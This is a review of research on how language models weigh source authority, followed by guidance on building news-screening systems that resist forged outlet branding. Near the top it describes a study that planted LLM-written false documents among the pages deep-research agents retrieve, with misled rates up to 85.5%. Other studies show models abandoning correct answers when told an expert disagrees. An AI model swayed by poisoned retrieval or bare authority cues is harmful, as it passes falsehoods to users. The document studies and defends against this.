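Research agents search the web, read the results and write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false documents among the pages that such agents retrieve. For each of 100 research tasks, they picked a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it, under the names of institutions with high, medium or low authority. They tested two open-source agent systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models, as well as Google's Gemini Deep Research.

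A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. None of the open-source agents' reports were misled without planted documents, and the table shows the percentage misled with them. The authority rows all use documents written as research papers, and the format rows all use high-authority institutions, so the first and fourth rows are the same test.

| Planted documents | Open-source agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
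|---|---|---|
| High authority | 61.0 | 54 |
| Medium authority | 57.7 | 46 |
| Low authority | 46.2 | 8 |
| Research paper | 61.0 | 54 |
| Blog | 53.0 | 41 |
| News article | 44.0 | 34 |
| Social media post | 37.5 | 28 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that format is a stronger cue than authority. That holds for the open-source agents, where the gap was 23.5 points for format and 14.8 for authority. For Gemini, the gap was larger for authority (46 points) than for format (26). News articles misled both the open-source agents and Gemini less often than blogs did, so looking like journalism was no great advantage in this study.

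The language model wrote a new document for every combination of institution and format, so the content could differ along with the label. A research paper has room for methods and figures that a social media post lacks, and an agent may reasonably find those more convincing. The authority levels have a similar problem, since a model may argue more carefully when writing for a prestigious institute than for a local forum.

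Timing mattered more than either cue. The open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that receives a false document early has time to find something that contradicts it.

### The same argument with and without an expert

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) has the cleanest test of authority. The test used 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. A model first answered, then learned that another assistant disagreed, and answered again. The other assistant was either anonymous or a specialist in the field, and in the main test it gave no reasons.

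The expert label made four of the five models change their answers 2.6 to 6.9 points more often than anonymous disagreement did. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answers 1.9 points less often and became 2.4 points more accurate.

In a stricter version, the anonymous and expert assistants gave the same two-sentence argument, and the prompts differed only in how they described the assistant. The table shows the effect of the expert label in percentage points.

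| Model | Answers changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +4.8 | −4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.6 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.0 | −1.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +2.4 | −1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.4 | −1.6 |

The increase in changed answers is statistically clear for each of the first three models. For the four newer ones, it is clear only when Tang and Lin pool them, with an average increase of 2.0 points and a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.3. GPT-4o mini is the only model whose accuracy fell by clearly more than chance would explain.

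A small rise in changed answers can be costly because most first answers are right. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *h* the share of correct answers that the model abandons, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *b* − *a* × *h*

If a model fixes a share *b* of its errors and abandons a share *h* of its correct answers, its accuracy rises only if *b* ÷ *h* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), where *a* is its starting accuracy. For a model that starts out 90% accurate, the threshold is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so it must fix errors at more than nine times the rate at which it abandons correct answers to improve. In the test with identical arguments, GPT-4o mini started at 91.8%. Facing an expert, it fixed 70.0% of its errors but abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers. Its accuracy therefore changed by 0.082 × 0.700 − 0.918 × 0.277,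 a loss of about 20 percentage points.

The expert label accounts for only about five of those 20 points. An anonymous assistant making the same argument would have caused the rest of the drop. Most of the loss came from disagreement, but someone who saw only the 20-point drop could easily attribute it to authority.

The models also responded to the expert's stated reliability. In a related test with bare answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 7.8% of its answers for an expert, 8.8% for an expert with a stated track record and 1.4% for an expert who "may be wrong". All five models in that test moved in the same direction, though by different amounts. Shapira and colleagues found a similar response to stated accuracy.

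### References that make a model more doubtful

An invented authority can also make a false story easier to detect. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 6,798 AI-written fake news articles, each revised in one of four ways: adding invented references to authorities, adding background detail, adding true facts, or making the style more journalistic. Gemini 3 Flash, the best detector, caught the articles with invented references more easily than those with added facts or a more journalistic style. GPT-5.1 showed a very similar pattern.

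Wang and colleagues suggest that an invented reference gives the detector one more thing to check. A model that knows an institution may notice that a quotation doesn't fit it, whereas an added true fact contains no error to find. But articles with extra background were also easier to catch, so the effect was not specific to authority. Wang and colleagues had no unrevised articles for comparison, so their results rank the four revisions but don't show whether adding an invented reference makes an article more or less believable.

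Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with no citation (the baseline), a real citation or an invented one. Each citation named an author, a journal and a year. Another language model, which had the correct answers, judged whether each response contained a factual error.

An invented citation raised all seven models' error rates on true claims, by 3 to 22 points. On false claims, it lowered the error rate by 7 to 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, raised it by up to 5 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and hardly changed it in DeepSeek V3.2.

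Llama, Claude and GPT made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, which suggests that citations made them less likely to accept a claim. Deference to citations would have had the opposite effect, because the models would have accepted more claims of both kinds. Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as models denying correct facts under pressure from authority, which does not fit this pattern well. Some doubt about the citations was reasonable, since half of them came from the wrong field, such as a law journal cited for a scientific claim. How far this mismatch explains the results is uncertain, because the judge recorded only whether a response contained an error and not whether it rejected the claim.

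Journal prestige made no consistent difference. Khurana and colleagues sorted journals into four tiers, and each model's error rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers, with no steady trend. The format of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats in five of the seven models, while giving only an author and a year was the least harmful in six.

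### Health claims from Reddit to the World Health Organization

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) separately varied the authority of the source and the strength of its evidence. Four models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 3 and GPT-4o) rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Four claims were clearly false, such as that 5G signals break the bonds in human DNA. Four were overstated, and four were broadly defensible but stated in absolute terms, such as that stretching before intense exercise does not improve performance.

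Each model then read a contrary claim and rated the original again. The contrary claim came from an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a professor of epidemiology or the World Health Organization (WHO). The evidence behind it ranged from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated trial of 8,200.

Qi and Lerman summarise the results with a measure called trust elasticity:

trust elasticity = movement towards the source ÷ (authority level × evidence level)

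Both levels run from 1 to 4. The average was close to zero for the clearly false claims, which Qi and Lerman describe as immunity. But dividing by the two levels makes movement towards a strong source look small. A two-point move scores 2 when the source is a Reddit user citing a pilot study, but 0.125 when it is the WHO citing a large trial. In the unadjusted figures in their appendix, all four models moved towards the clearly false claims as authority rose, by one to two points when the source was the WHO.

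The appendix also reports that authority backfired on the absolute claims, because the models' agreement with these claims fell further as the source became more prestigious. This seems to misread the direction of the effect. The models had mostly agreed with these claims at first, so the contrary claim was pushing them to disagree, and a fall in agreement means they were persuaded. The main text corrects for direction and finds "no consistent backfire". On both kinds of claim, then, the models moved towards the more authoritative source.

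Some models changed their answers even when the source had no authority. Llama went from strongly agreeing to strongly disagreeing with the claim about stretching after reading a Reddit user's account of a 24-person study. This helps explain why, in the same data, source authority had less effect on Llama than on GPT-4o. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source moved GPT-4o further than a less authoritative one in 75% of comparisons, averaged over the 12 claims, but moved Llama further in only 34%. A small authority effect therefore doesn't show that a model resists persuasion, because a model that any source can persuade will also show little preference for experts.

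### Labels that swayed people more than models

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of author labels on 505 Americans and three language models. Each participant read 32 comments on news stories and rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. The comments carried one of four labels (written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI assistance, or by AI with human assistance) or none.

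People who saw no label rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average. The average was 2.53 with the AI label and 2.59 for AI with human assistance, but 3.35 for a human author and 3.37 for a human with AI assistance. The human labels therefore raised the ratings, and the AI label did not lower them. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same labels, and no two labels produced significantly different ratings of how logical the comments were. This was also true when Nahar and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step or to act as expert evaluators.

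These results are too narrow to support the conclusion that models are less sensitive than people to sources in general. The labels named kinds of author rather than outlets, and knowing whether a human or an AI wrote a comment is almost no help in judging whether its reasoning holds. The comment also contained everything needed to judge its logic, while the text of a news story is often not enough to show whether the story is true.

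People do not always respond to outlets' names either. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing Publishers Does Not Effectively Reduce Susceptibility to Misinformation on Social Media*, showed headlines to nearly 7,000 Americans with or without prominent information about the publisher, such as its logo. The publisher information had little effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were or whether they would share them. Headlines from distrusted publishers tended to be implausible already, so readers usually learned little more from the publisher's name.

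People rated a plausible headline as less accurate when they saw that it came from a distrusted publisher. Dias and colleagues checked a set of headlines from such publishers and found that most of the plausible ones were true, so showing the publisher's name would have made readers' judgements worse. A screening model makes the same kind of error when it marks down a true story because of its outlet.

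### When the author does not fit the opinion

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral how much they agreed with 4,800 opinion statements on 24 social and political topics. The prompt either gave no author or attributed the statement to one of nine authors, including "a person", a person from France, China or the United States, and each of the four models.

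When no author was named, agreement averaged above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 points. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by about 24 points and Grok's by about 14.

One example suggests why. Grok wrote a statement in favour of recognising Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek rated its agreement at 85% when told the author was "a person" and 0% when told the author was a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. DeepSeek seems to have been judging whether the opinion suited its supposed author. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a person from China than with unattributed ones, so it does not seem to distrust Chinese authors in general.

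Something similar may have happened with Reuters, AP and BBC News. Their names made two models less likely to accept a claim, but only when all three reports were identical. A famous name raises expectations about the text beneath it, and a text that falls short may be accepted less often than it would be under an unknown name.

### Prior knowledge and uncertainty

There is only weak evidence that these differences arise because models defer to authority when they don't know the answer. By Qi and Lerman's measure, models shifted less on clearly false claims, but the three kinds of claim also differed in wording, and the measure itself makes the comparison doubtful. Khurana and colleagues found the most errors in general knowledge, where models ought to know the most. Invented citations raised Llama's error rate on true general-knowledge claims to 78%, though academic journal citations suit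 such claims poorly. Metales and colleagues tested claims about invented people, whom the models knew nothing about, and attributing the claims to famous outlets did not make them more believable to the models.

Two of the teams also looked at the models' internal scores. Tang and Lin found that changed answers were closer to even odds than unchanged ones in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. But they took the scores after the disagreement, which may itself have made the models unsure. Qi and Lerman related persuasion to two measures of uncertainty in Qwen and Llama. The strongest correlation in each model was just under 0.2, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. A better test would measure a model's confidence in each claim first and then add the source.

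The models' different detection rates without a hint explain some of the differences more simply. Claude 3.5 Haiku caught only 7.1% of the misleading pieces in DeceptionDecoded without a hint, so its rate could fall by at most 7.1 points, and it fell by 6.3 with the trusting hint. GPT-4o caught 71% without a hint, and its rate fell by 42 points. We can therefore infer little from these two drops about which model trusts reputable outlets more.

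### Model size and age

Larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to sway. Llama 3.3 70B was the most persuadable of the four models Qi and Lerman tested, by their measure, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was about half as persuadable. An invented citation raised errors on true claims by 10.2 points in Gemma 4 31B and by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 4B. Of the three language models that Zhu and colleagues tested, the one that scored highest on a general index of ability was misled most often in WebThinker, while the one that scored lowest was misled most often in DeerFlow.

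These results show that a bigger model is not always safer, but they do not isolate the effect of size, because the models also came from different companies or generations and had different training. Even the two Gemma models are a generation apart.

Expert labels may influence newer models less. With identical arguments, the label added 4.4 to 5.6 points in the three older models Tang and Lin tested and 1.2 to 2.4 points in the four newer ones. The two groups were tested separately and the margins of error overlap, so the difference is promising but not yet firmly established.

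### The cue and the question

The kind of cue matters, as Tang and Lin's experiment shows within single models. With the excerpt and the opposing answer unchanged, an expert who "may be wrong" persuaded models less than an expert without that warning. Cues about how likely the source is to be right seem to persuade models more than signs of status do. Journal prestige and labels for human and AI authors had no consistent effect, much like the bylines and quoted authorities on Liao and Cao's screenshots. This comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different models and tasks.

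The size of the effect depends at least as much on what else changes along with the cue. When experimenters changed only the description of the source, most effects were a few points. The main exceptions were DeepSeek's and Grok's ratings of political opinions. Two of the largest effects came from tests that changed more than the source. In DeceptionDecoded, a hint suggested the answer, and in Gemini's research reports, the documents also differed in other ways.

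The effect of the question is hard to separate from the effect of the source label, because each team asked a different question. Nahar and colleagues asked about logic, Germani and Spitale about agreement, and Wu and colleagues about intent, and none tried the others' questions on the same material. A human-author label might have no effect on a model's ratings of logic, while an outlet's name still affects its judgement of whether a claim is true. Testing both kinds of label on the same texts, with both questions, would show whether this happens.

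Zhu and colleagues come closest to varying the task while keeping the text the same. Before the experiment, five models with access to search checked each planted document, and the researchers kept only the documents that all five rejected as false. Three of those models then ran the open-source agents, which endorsed the same false conclusions in more than half of their reports when the documents looked like papers from high-authority institutions. Because the documents were selected for unanimous rejection, that rejection doesn't show how well the models check documents in general. But it does show that the three models often repeated falsehoods in their reports that they could identify when asked to check the documents.

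## Designing and testing a screening system that sees source names

A platform that screens posts for false news has to decide how much weight to give an outlet's name. As an invented example, suppose it receives 10,000 posts that carry the name of a wire service, an agency such as Reuters or AFP that sells its reports to other outlets. Among posts that really come from the agency, 1% are false. Among forgeries, 95% are false, and the other 5% are true stories to which forgers attached the agency's name.

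If 1% of the posts are forgeries and the platform passes everything with the agency's name on it, 194 false posts get through: 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones and 95 of the 100 forgeries. If 20% are forgeries, 1,980 false posts get through: 80 of the 8,000 genuine ones and 1,900 of the 2,000 forgeries. A post with the agency's name on it is about ten times as likely to be false in the second case, even though 1% of the agency's own posts are false in both.

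If f is the share of forgeries, the share of false posts is:

0.01 × (1 − f) + 0.95 × f = 0.01 + 0.94f

Suppose also that 10% of posts with no named source are false. Once f rises above about 9.6%, posts with the agency's name are more likely to be false than posts with no named source. A model cannot work out f from a single screenshot, so the platform has to measure it.

### Forged outlet branding since 2023

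Several groups count false reports that carry real outlets' names. According to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), NewsGuard found at least 906 such fakes from Russian influence operations between March 2023 and September 2026. Forgers used Euronews's name most often (82 times), followed by Libération (39), BFM (35), France 24 (34) and the BBC (30). NewsGuard also counted 25 fakes that used its own name.

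NewsGuard attributes the fakes to three campaigns:

- Matryoshka posts about a dozen crude fake videos a day on X and Telegram.
- Storm-1516 makes fewer, more elaborate fakes and spreads them through networks of X accounts, often reaching tens of millions of views.
- Doppelganger copied whole news websites, but has slowed sharply since 2024. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”*, investigates the team of Russian propagandists behind it.

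Matryoshka's operators make videos containing false claims and put the logo of an outlet or institution on them, according to Maldita.es (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that at least 35 such videos circulated around the Winter Olympics in Milan. In June, the investigative group Bellingcat said that a campaign against Ukraine's president had used its name and logo (CP24, 2026). Before the American midterm elections, 16 videos with the CNN logo showed supposed celebrities attacking Democrats, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026).

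Some forgers target newsrooms and fact-checkers. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* describes one such campaign, with more than 700 emails and nearly 600 falsified items recorded since September 2024. The falsified items may include some of the fakes that NewsGuard counted, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

It is hard to tell how fast the practice is growing. NewsGuard found 44 fakes between January and June 2025 and 421 in the same months of 2026, and the headline of its *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* gave this as a rise of 850% in a year. Novaknown explains that NewsGuard later dropped the headline because its 2025 searches had been less rigorous and the figure may have overstated the increase.

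None of these counts gives a forgery rate, which also requires the number of genuine posts. Euronews's 82 fakes amount to about two a month, and the broadcaster publishes far more genuine reports than that every day. The forgery rate is therefore probably tiny across everything that carries its name, but it could be very high among videos with its logo from anonymous Telegram accounts. A platform would do better to estimate a separate rate for each distribution channel, for example by checking a few hundred posts from each by hand, than to apply one rate to the name everywhere.

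There is little evidence about how platforms handled these forgeries. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* describes six videos from 18 August 2026 about the Swedish election. Each had the branding of a different outlet: Dagens Nyheter, TVP World, AFP, Der Spiegel, Euronews and DW. The research group Antibot4Navalny and Sweden's public broadcaster exposed them the next day, but another fake Euronews video appeared the day after that. There seems to be no published record of how a platform's screening model classified these videos, or of what AI assistants told people who asked about them. Designers therefore have to rely mostly on laboratory experiments.

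### Hiding the source on the first pass

The system can start by asking a model to judge the content without seeing its source. Software removes the outlet's name, web address, byline and agency credit from the text, and covers the masthead and address bar in a screenshot. The model then judges whether the available evidence supports the main claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Hiding the source protects this judgement from forged names. Liao and Cao point out that an attacker could use a trusted masthead to make weak content look credible, or a distrusted one to discredit a well-supported story.

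Germani and Spitale also recommend removing all information about the author and running the same question with and without a source. This advice appears in *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, AlphaGalileo's press release about their study. They also suggest having the model score evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments. That may help with essays, but a well-written forgery could score highly on all four. Their study asked models how far they agreed with opinions, so it did not test this advice on factual claims.

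Sometimes the source is part of the claim. In April 2025, forgers published a fake BBC report that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had sought asylum. A post that reads "The BBC reports that Zelenska has sought asylum" claims both that she sought asylum and that the BBC reported it. The model can judge the first claim with the outlet hidden, but the second needs a different check. The software should also leave in the officials and documents that an article cites, because a fact-checker would need them to follow up the story.

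Hiding the name will not make every outlet anonymous. Classifiers trained on Reuters copy could recognise the outlet from its house style alone, and a language model may be able to do the same. Asking the model to guess the outlet from the masked text would show how much identifying information remains, though a correct guess would not prove that the model uses that information when judging the claim.

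### Confirming who published a report

Ordinary software can check the attribution without using the model. It should take the outlet's web address from the platform's own list and search that site for the report, rather than follow a link in the post, which could lead to a fake site. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, found a fake Le Monde page whose address was lemonde.com.co, and a fake page of the German newspaper Bild at bild-news.ltd. A rule that accepted any address containing "lemonde" would have let the first one through.

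The software also has to compare the details, because matching only the headline or the opening seconds could lead it to accept a forgery as real. According to Euronews, one of the most widely circulated Olympics fakes was a doctored version of an existing report. A familiar voice doesn't show that a report is real either, since forgers have cloned the voices of Euronews reporters.

This check may find that the outlet published the report, that the outlet denies publishing it, or neither. Le Point, for example, denied publishing a story that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers evacuated to France had deserted and joined gangs. If the check finds neither, the report may still be genuine, because it could be very new, behind a paywall or available only to an agency's subscribers. The platform should then give the post no credit for the outlet's name, but it should not treat the post as a proven forgery.

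In the opening example, a perfect check would stop every forgery and leave only the agency's own errors. That would reduce the number of false posts from 194 to 99 if 1% of posts are forgeries, and from 1,980 to 80 if 20% are. Suppose instead that the check misses 10% of forgeries and fails to find 2% of genuine reports. With 1% forgeries, it stops 90 forgeries but also 198 genuine posts. With 20%, it stops 1,800 forgeries and 160 genuine posts. When forgeries are rare, most posts that fail the check are genuine, so the platform should review them before removing them.

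### What a signed content credential proves

A publisher can also attach signed information about a file's origin. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. In outline, it works like this:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It writes a manifest, which contains the hash and statements about how the file was made and edited.
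3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher should have.
4. A reader's software uses the matching public key to check the signature, and recomputes the hash to check that the file has not changed.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed those statements about that file. The reader's software needs a trusted certificate to connect the key with, say, Reuters. If a forger copies a Reuters manifest onto another video, the hashes in the manifest won't match that video. If the forger signs with a different key, the signature may be valid, but the certificate will not identify the signer as Reuters.

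Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, stress that a valid credential can show how a file was produced without proving that the event took place. OpenAI's image generator GPT Image 2.5 attaches C2PA credentials, so a fully synthetic picture can have a valid one. A system should therefore check the manifest's contents and who signed it, because a tick that means only "signature valid" could mislead people.

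Many genuine posts will have no credential, because taking a screenshot, converting a file or uploading it to a platform that re-encodes it can remove the manifest. A screenshot of a real Reuters article will lack a credential, just like a screenshot of a forged article. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence of forgery, at least until most genuine posts keep theirs.

### Combining the evidence without counting the name twice

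The system should merge reprints before counting how many outlets support a claim, because reprints made some models more likely to accept false claims in the study of copied reports. It should also leave out reports whose attribution it cannot confirm. The six videos about the Swedish election carried six outlets' names but came from one operation, so a system that relied on the logos could have counted them as six independent sources.

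The system should keep the verdict on the claim, the result of the attribution check and the rating of the source in separate fields. A moderator can then see whether the system flagged the evidence, the attribution or the outlet's record. Su and colleagues suggest designs that use reliability labels for the confidence score and the search decision, but not for the verdict. Two separate model calls would do this, as long as the call that produces the verdict never receives the label.

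Hiding the source throws away real evidence if the system never brings it back. Suppose a model that cannot see the source flags 10% of true posts and 50% of false ones. If 1% of the 10,000 posts are forgeries, it flags 981 true posts and 97 false ones. Most of those true posts come from an agency that is right 99% of the time, and a person who knew that would not want to hold them back.

Once the system has confirmed a post's source, it should take the source into account again. In 10,000 posts that all come from the agency, for example, the model would flag 50 of the 100 false ones and 990 of the 9,900 true ones, so a flagged post would have a 4.8% chance of being false. In 10,000 unconfirmed posts from a channel where 20% are forgeries, it would flag 990 false posts and 802 true ones, so a flagged post would have a 55% chance of being false. The platform could reasonably pass the flagged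 posts from the agency and send those from the channel to a human reviewer.

This design counts the source's record once, with a weight that the platform can inspect and change. If the model had also seen the name on the first pass, the record could have influenced the result twice. The calculation assumes that the model catches forgeries as often as it catches the agency's own mistakes, which the platform would have to test.

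Designers also have to decide whether a low source rating can ever justify answering "not enough information". Su and colleagues think this depends on how the system's verdicts are used. A system that sends uncertain cases to human fact-checkers may accept such answers. A system that publishes its verdicts directly, or whose source labels an attacker could change, needs the stricter rule that a label must not alter the verdict.

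### Why telling a model to ignore the source gives different results

An easier option is to leave the source visible and tell the model to ignore it. Three teams tried instructions like this, and their results look contradictory.

| Study | Question | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Which of three articles would you publish? | Set aside preconceptions about outlets and focus on quality | Little change, and sometimes a stronger preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets |
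| Liao and Cao | Is this a credible news source? | Weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet | The gap between high-rated and low-rated names fell by 89%, from 5.79 to 0.65 points of log-odds |
| Su and colleagues | Does the evidence support the claim? | Base the verdict on the evidence and use labels for confidence and search | Swapping labels changed more verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons |

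The instruction's wording explains much of the third result. Su and colleagues told the models, "Do not let the trust label flip the verdict." But Su and colleagues also told the models to request another search, "rather than committing to a definitive verdict", if the only relevant evidence came from low-trust sources. Changing a claim's sources from HIGH to LOW triggers the second rule. For the trained 4-billion-parameter model on AVeriTeC, the instruction raised the share of confident verdicts that changed from 8.9% to 20.0%, and 18.6 of those 20 percentage points involved abstention.

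The instruction evidently did change the models' behaviour. When a swap lowered trust in a claim's sources on AVeriTeC, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's search requests rose by 73.6 percentage points, compared with 11.7 under the plainer prompt. Complete reversals between "supports" and "refutes" became less common in all six comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter models, but more common in all three with Veri-R1. If abstentions are acceptable, the instruction arguably helped the 8-billion-parameter models. However, it lowered the trained 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AVeriTeC from 61.7% to 57.1%.

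The other two experiments differ in how much information the model could use besides the name. Khan and colleagues made the model pick one of the professional reports of the same event, which may be similar in quality. Liao and Cao used articles that differed clearly in their sourcing, so a model told to judge the evidence could use that difference. Their instruction also changed the question from one about the outlet to one about the article.

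An instruction probably works best if it gives the model something specific to judge and doesn't include another rule that makes it consider the source. This is a guess, because the teams used different models and measures. Liao and Cao measured log-odds, for example, while Khan and colleagues counted only final choices. Trying all three wordings on the same model and articles would be a better test.

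Even the successful instruction might make a screening system flag true reports simply because they rely on anonymous sources, since it made Qwen2.5-VL-7B reject poorly sourced articles, including those under trusted names. Removing the name is more reliable because it does not depend on the model following an instruction. It also works with closed models, unlike steering, which needs access to their internal vectors.

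### Real entertainment news that models call fake

Hiding the source does not stop models from flagging real articles as fake. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models the text of real articles without source names and asked whether each was real or fake. The articles came from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity news, and included 1,421 entertainment gossip articles and 379 hard news articles on subjects such as politics and crime.

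DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled 17.5% of the real entertainment articles fake, compared with 7.4% of the real hard news articles. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes, with no meaningful difference between the two kinds of news.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had also sorted the articles into the two groups. Two human coders checked 400 of its labels, and their agreed labels matched 93% of them. GPT-5.2, which did none of the sorting, showed a similar gap, so the sorting is unlikely to have created the whole effect.

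The writing style does not seem to explain it either. Lai had 50 entertainment articles rewritten in the style of hard news. DeepSeek wrongly called five of them fake before the rewriting and five afterwards. It corrected three of its errors but made three new ones. GPT-5.2's errors rose from 11 to 16. Fifty articles are too few to rule out a modest effect, but rewriting clearly does not reliably reduce errors.

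Lai examined the explanations that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 gave for 85 mistaken judgements. Of these, 29 treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, 21 expressed distrust of entertainment journalism as a genre, six did both, and 29 did neither. A model that has only the article to go on can reasonably doubt a claim about a celebrity's marriage. But the models had to choose between "real" and "fake", so some of these errors may reflect reasonable doubt that they had no other way to express. An "unsure" option would help to separate such doubt from genuine errors.

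Lai also told the models to act as fact-checkers who specialise in entertainment news. DeepSeek then corrected 77 of 155 errors, with no sign that it missed more fake articles. The same prompt evidently made GPT-5.2 worse. In a smaller test, the model corrected three of 33 errors but made seven new ones.

Before testing that prompt, Lai reran the original on all 249 real entertainment articles that DeepSeek had called fake. DeepSeek changed its answer on 94 of them (38%), even though the temperature setting, which controls randomness, was at zero. Without the rerun, Lai could have credited the new prompt with corrections that would have happened anyway. The 38% probably overstates how often DeepSeek changes its answers in general, because articles that a model got wrong are likely to be closer calls than most.

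These error rates matter more when most articles are real. With the original prompt, DeepSeek caught 51.3% of 347 fake entertainment articles. In a queue of 9,500 real articles and 500 fake ones, the same rates would produce about 1,660 false alarms and 257 correct flags. Confirming the publisher would help clear many of the false alarms, provided the publisher has a good record.

### Outlets that the model does not know

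That last step helps a small outlet less, because confirming that it published a story doesn't show how accurate it usually is. A model that doesn't recognize the outlet's name may rely on other cues, such as page design. When Liao and Cao asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a source with a generic masthead was credible, its average score was +0.76 on the broadsheet page and 0.00 on the tabloid page. Those scores correspond to a 68% and a 50% probability of answering Yes. A system that required 60% would accept the unknown outlet on the broadsheet page and reject it on the tabloid page, while the New York Times, at +6.32, would pass easily.

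The system should therefore not treat a source with no known record as if it had a bad one. It could search for other evidence instead of flagging the post, but a lack of further coverage may mean little, since a small-town paper may be the only outlet to report a fire on the local ferry. A platform also cannot assume that forgers use only famous names, because they have impersonated the Yorkshire Post and the French regional paper La Montagne.

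Outlets with poor reputations sometimes get important stories first. Lai mentions that the celebrity site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it, and that the National Enquirer broke the story of the politician John Edwards's affair. A system that flagged everything from such outlets would have flagged both reports. Platforms should measure false positives separately for small outlets, low-rated outlets and each kind of news, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate in one group.

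### A label-swap test with a worked count

A team can test its own system with a few hundred stories. The test below changes the outlet's name, but the same steps work for logos, web addresses and reliability labels.

1. Collect stories from the platform's own queue that fact-checkers have already settled, half of them true and half false. Include small outlets and entertainment news.
2. Make three copies of each story, with a famous outlet's name, an invented outlet's name and no name. Change nothing else, and keep the copies off the public internet.
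3. Ask the exact question that the live system uses, and allow the answers "pass", "flag" and "unsure".
4. Run the famous-name copies twice, to see how many answers change when the input does not.
5. Count reversals between "pass" and "flag" separately from changes to or from "unsure", and count true and false stories separately.

The copies with no name show whether the famous name raised trust or the invented one lowered it. Here is an invented result for 200 true and 200 false stories when the invented name replaces the famous one:

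| Change in answer | True stories | False stories |
|---|---|---|
| Pass to flag | 13 | 8 |
| Flag to pass | 1 | 2 |
| To or from unsure | 20 | 16 |
| No change | 166 | 174 |

The name changed 60 of 400 answers (15%). Of those changes, 36 involved "unsure" and 24 (6% of all answers) were reversals between "pass" and "flag". Suppose that running the famous-name copies a second time also changed 14 answers, four of them reversals. Some of the 60 changes are then probably noise. But noise should cause about as many reversals in one direction as in the other, and here 21 went from "pass" to "flag" and only three went the other way. A split that uneven would occur by chance about three times in 10,000.

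The 13 true stories that passed only under the famous name were false positives under the invented one, an error that a small outlet would suffer. Eight false stories also passed only under the famous name, and a forger could exploit these false negatives. Three stories went the other way, so on balance the system flagged 12 more true stories and six more false ones under the invented name.

Those numbers come from a test set in which half the posts are false, which is unlikely in a real queue. If 95% of 10,000 posts are true, at the same rates the system would flag 570 more true posts (12 ÷ 200 × 9,500) and catch 15 more false ones (6 ÷ 200 × 500). That is 38 more true posts flagged for each additional false post caught, compared with two in the test set.

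If the team then changes the prompt or retrains the model, for instance with trust-swap augmentation, it should repeat the test with new stories and a kind of swap not used in training. Su and colleagues found that adding a reward for consistent verdicts to training with this augmentation reduced verdict changes under the swap they had trained on, but made them more frequent when they lowered every label by one step instead.
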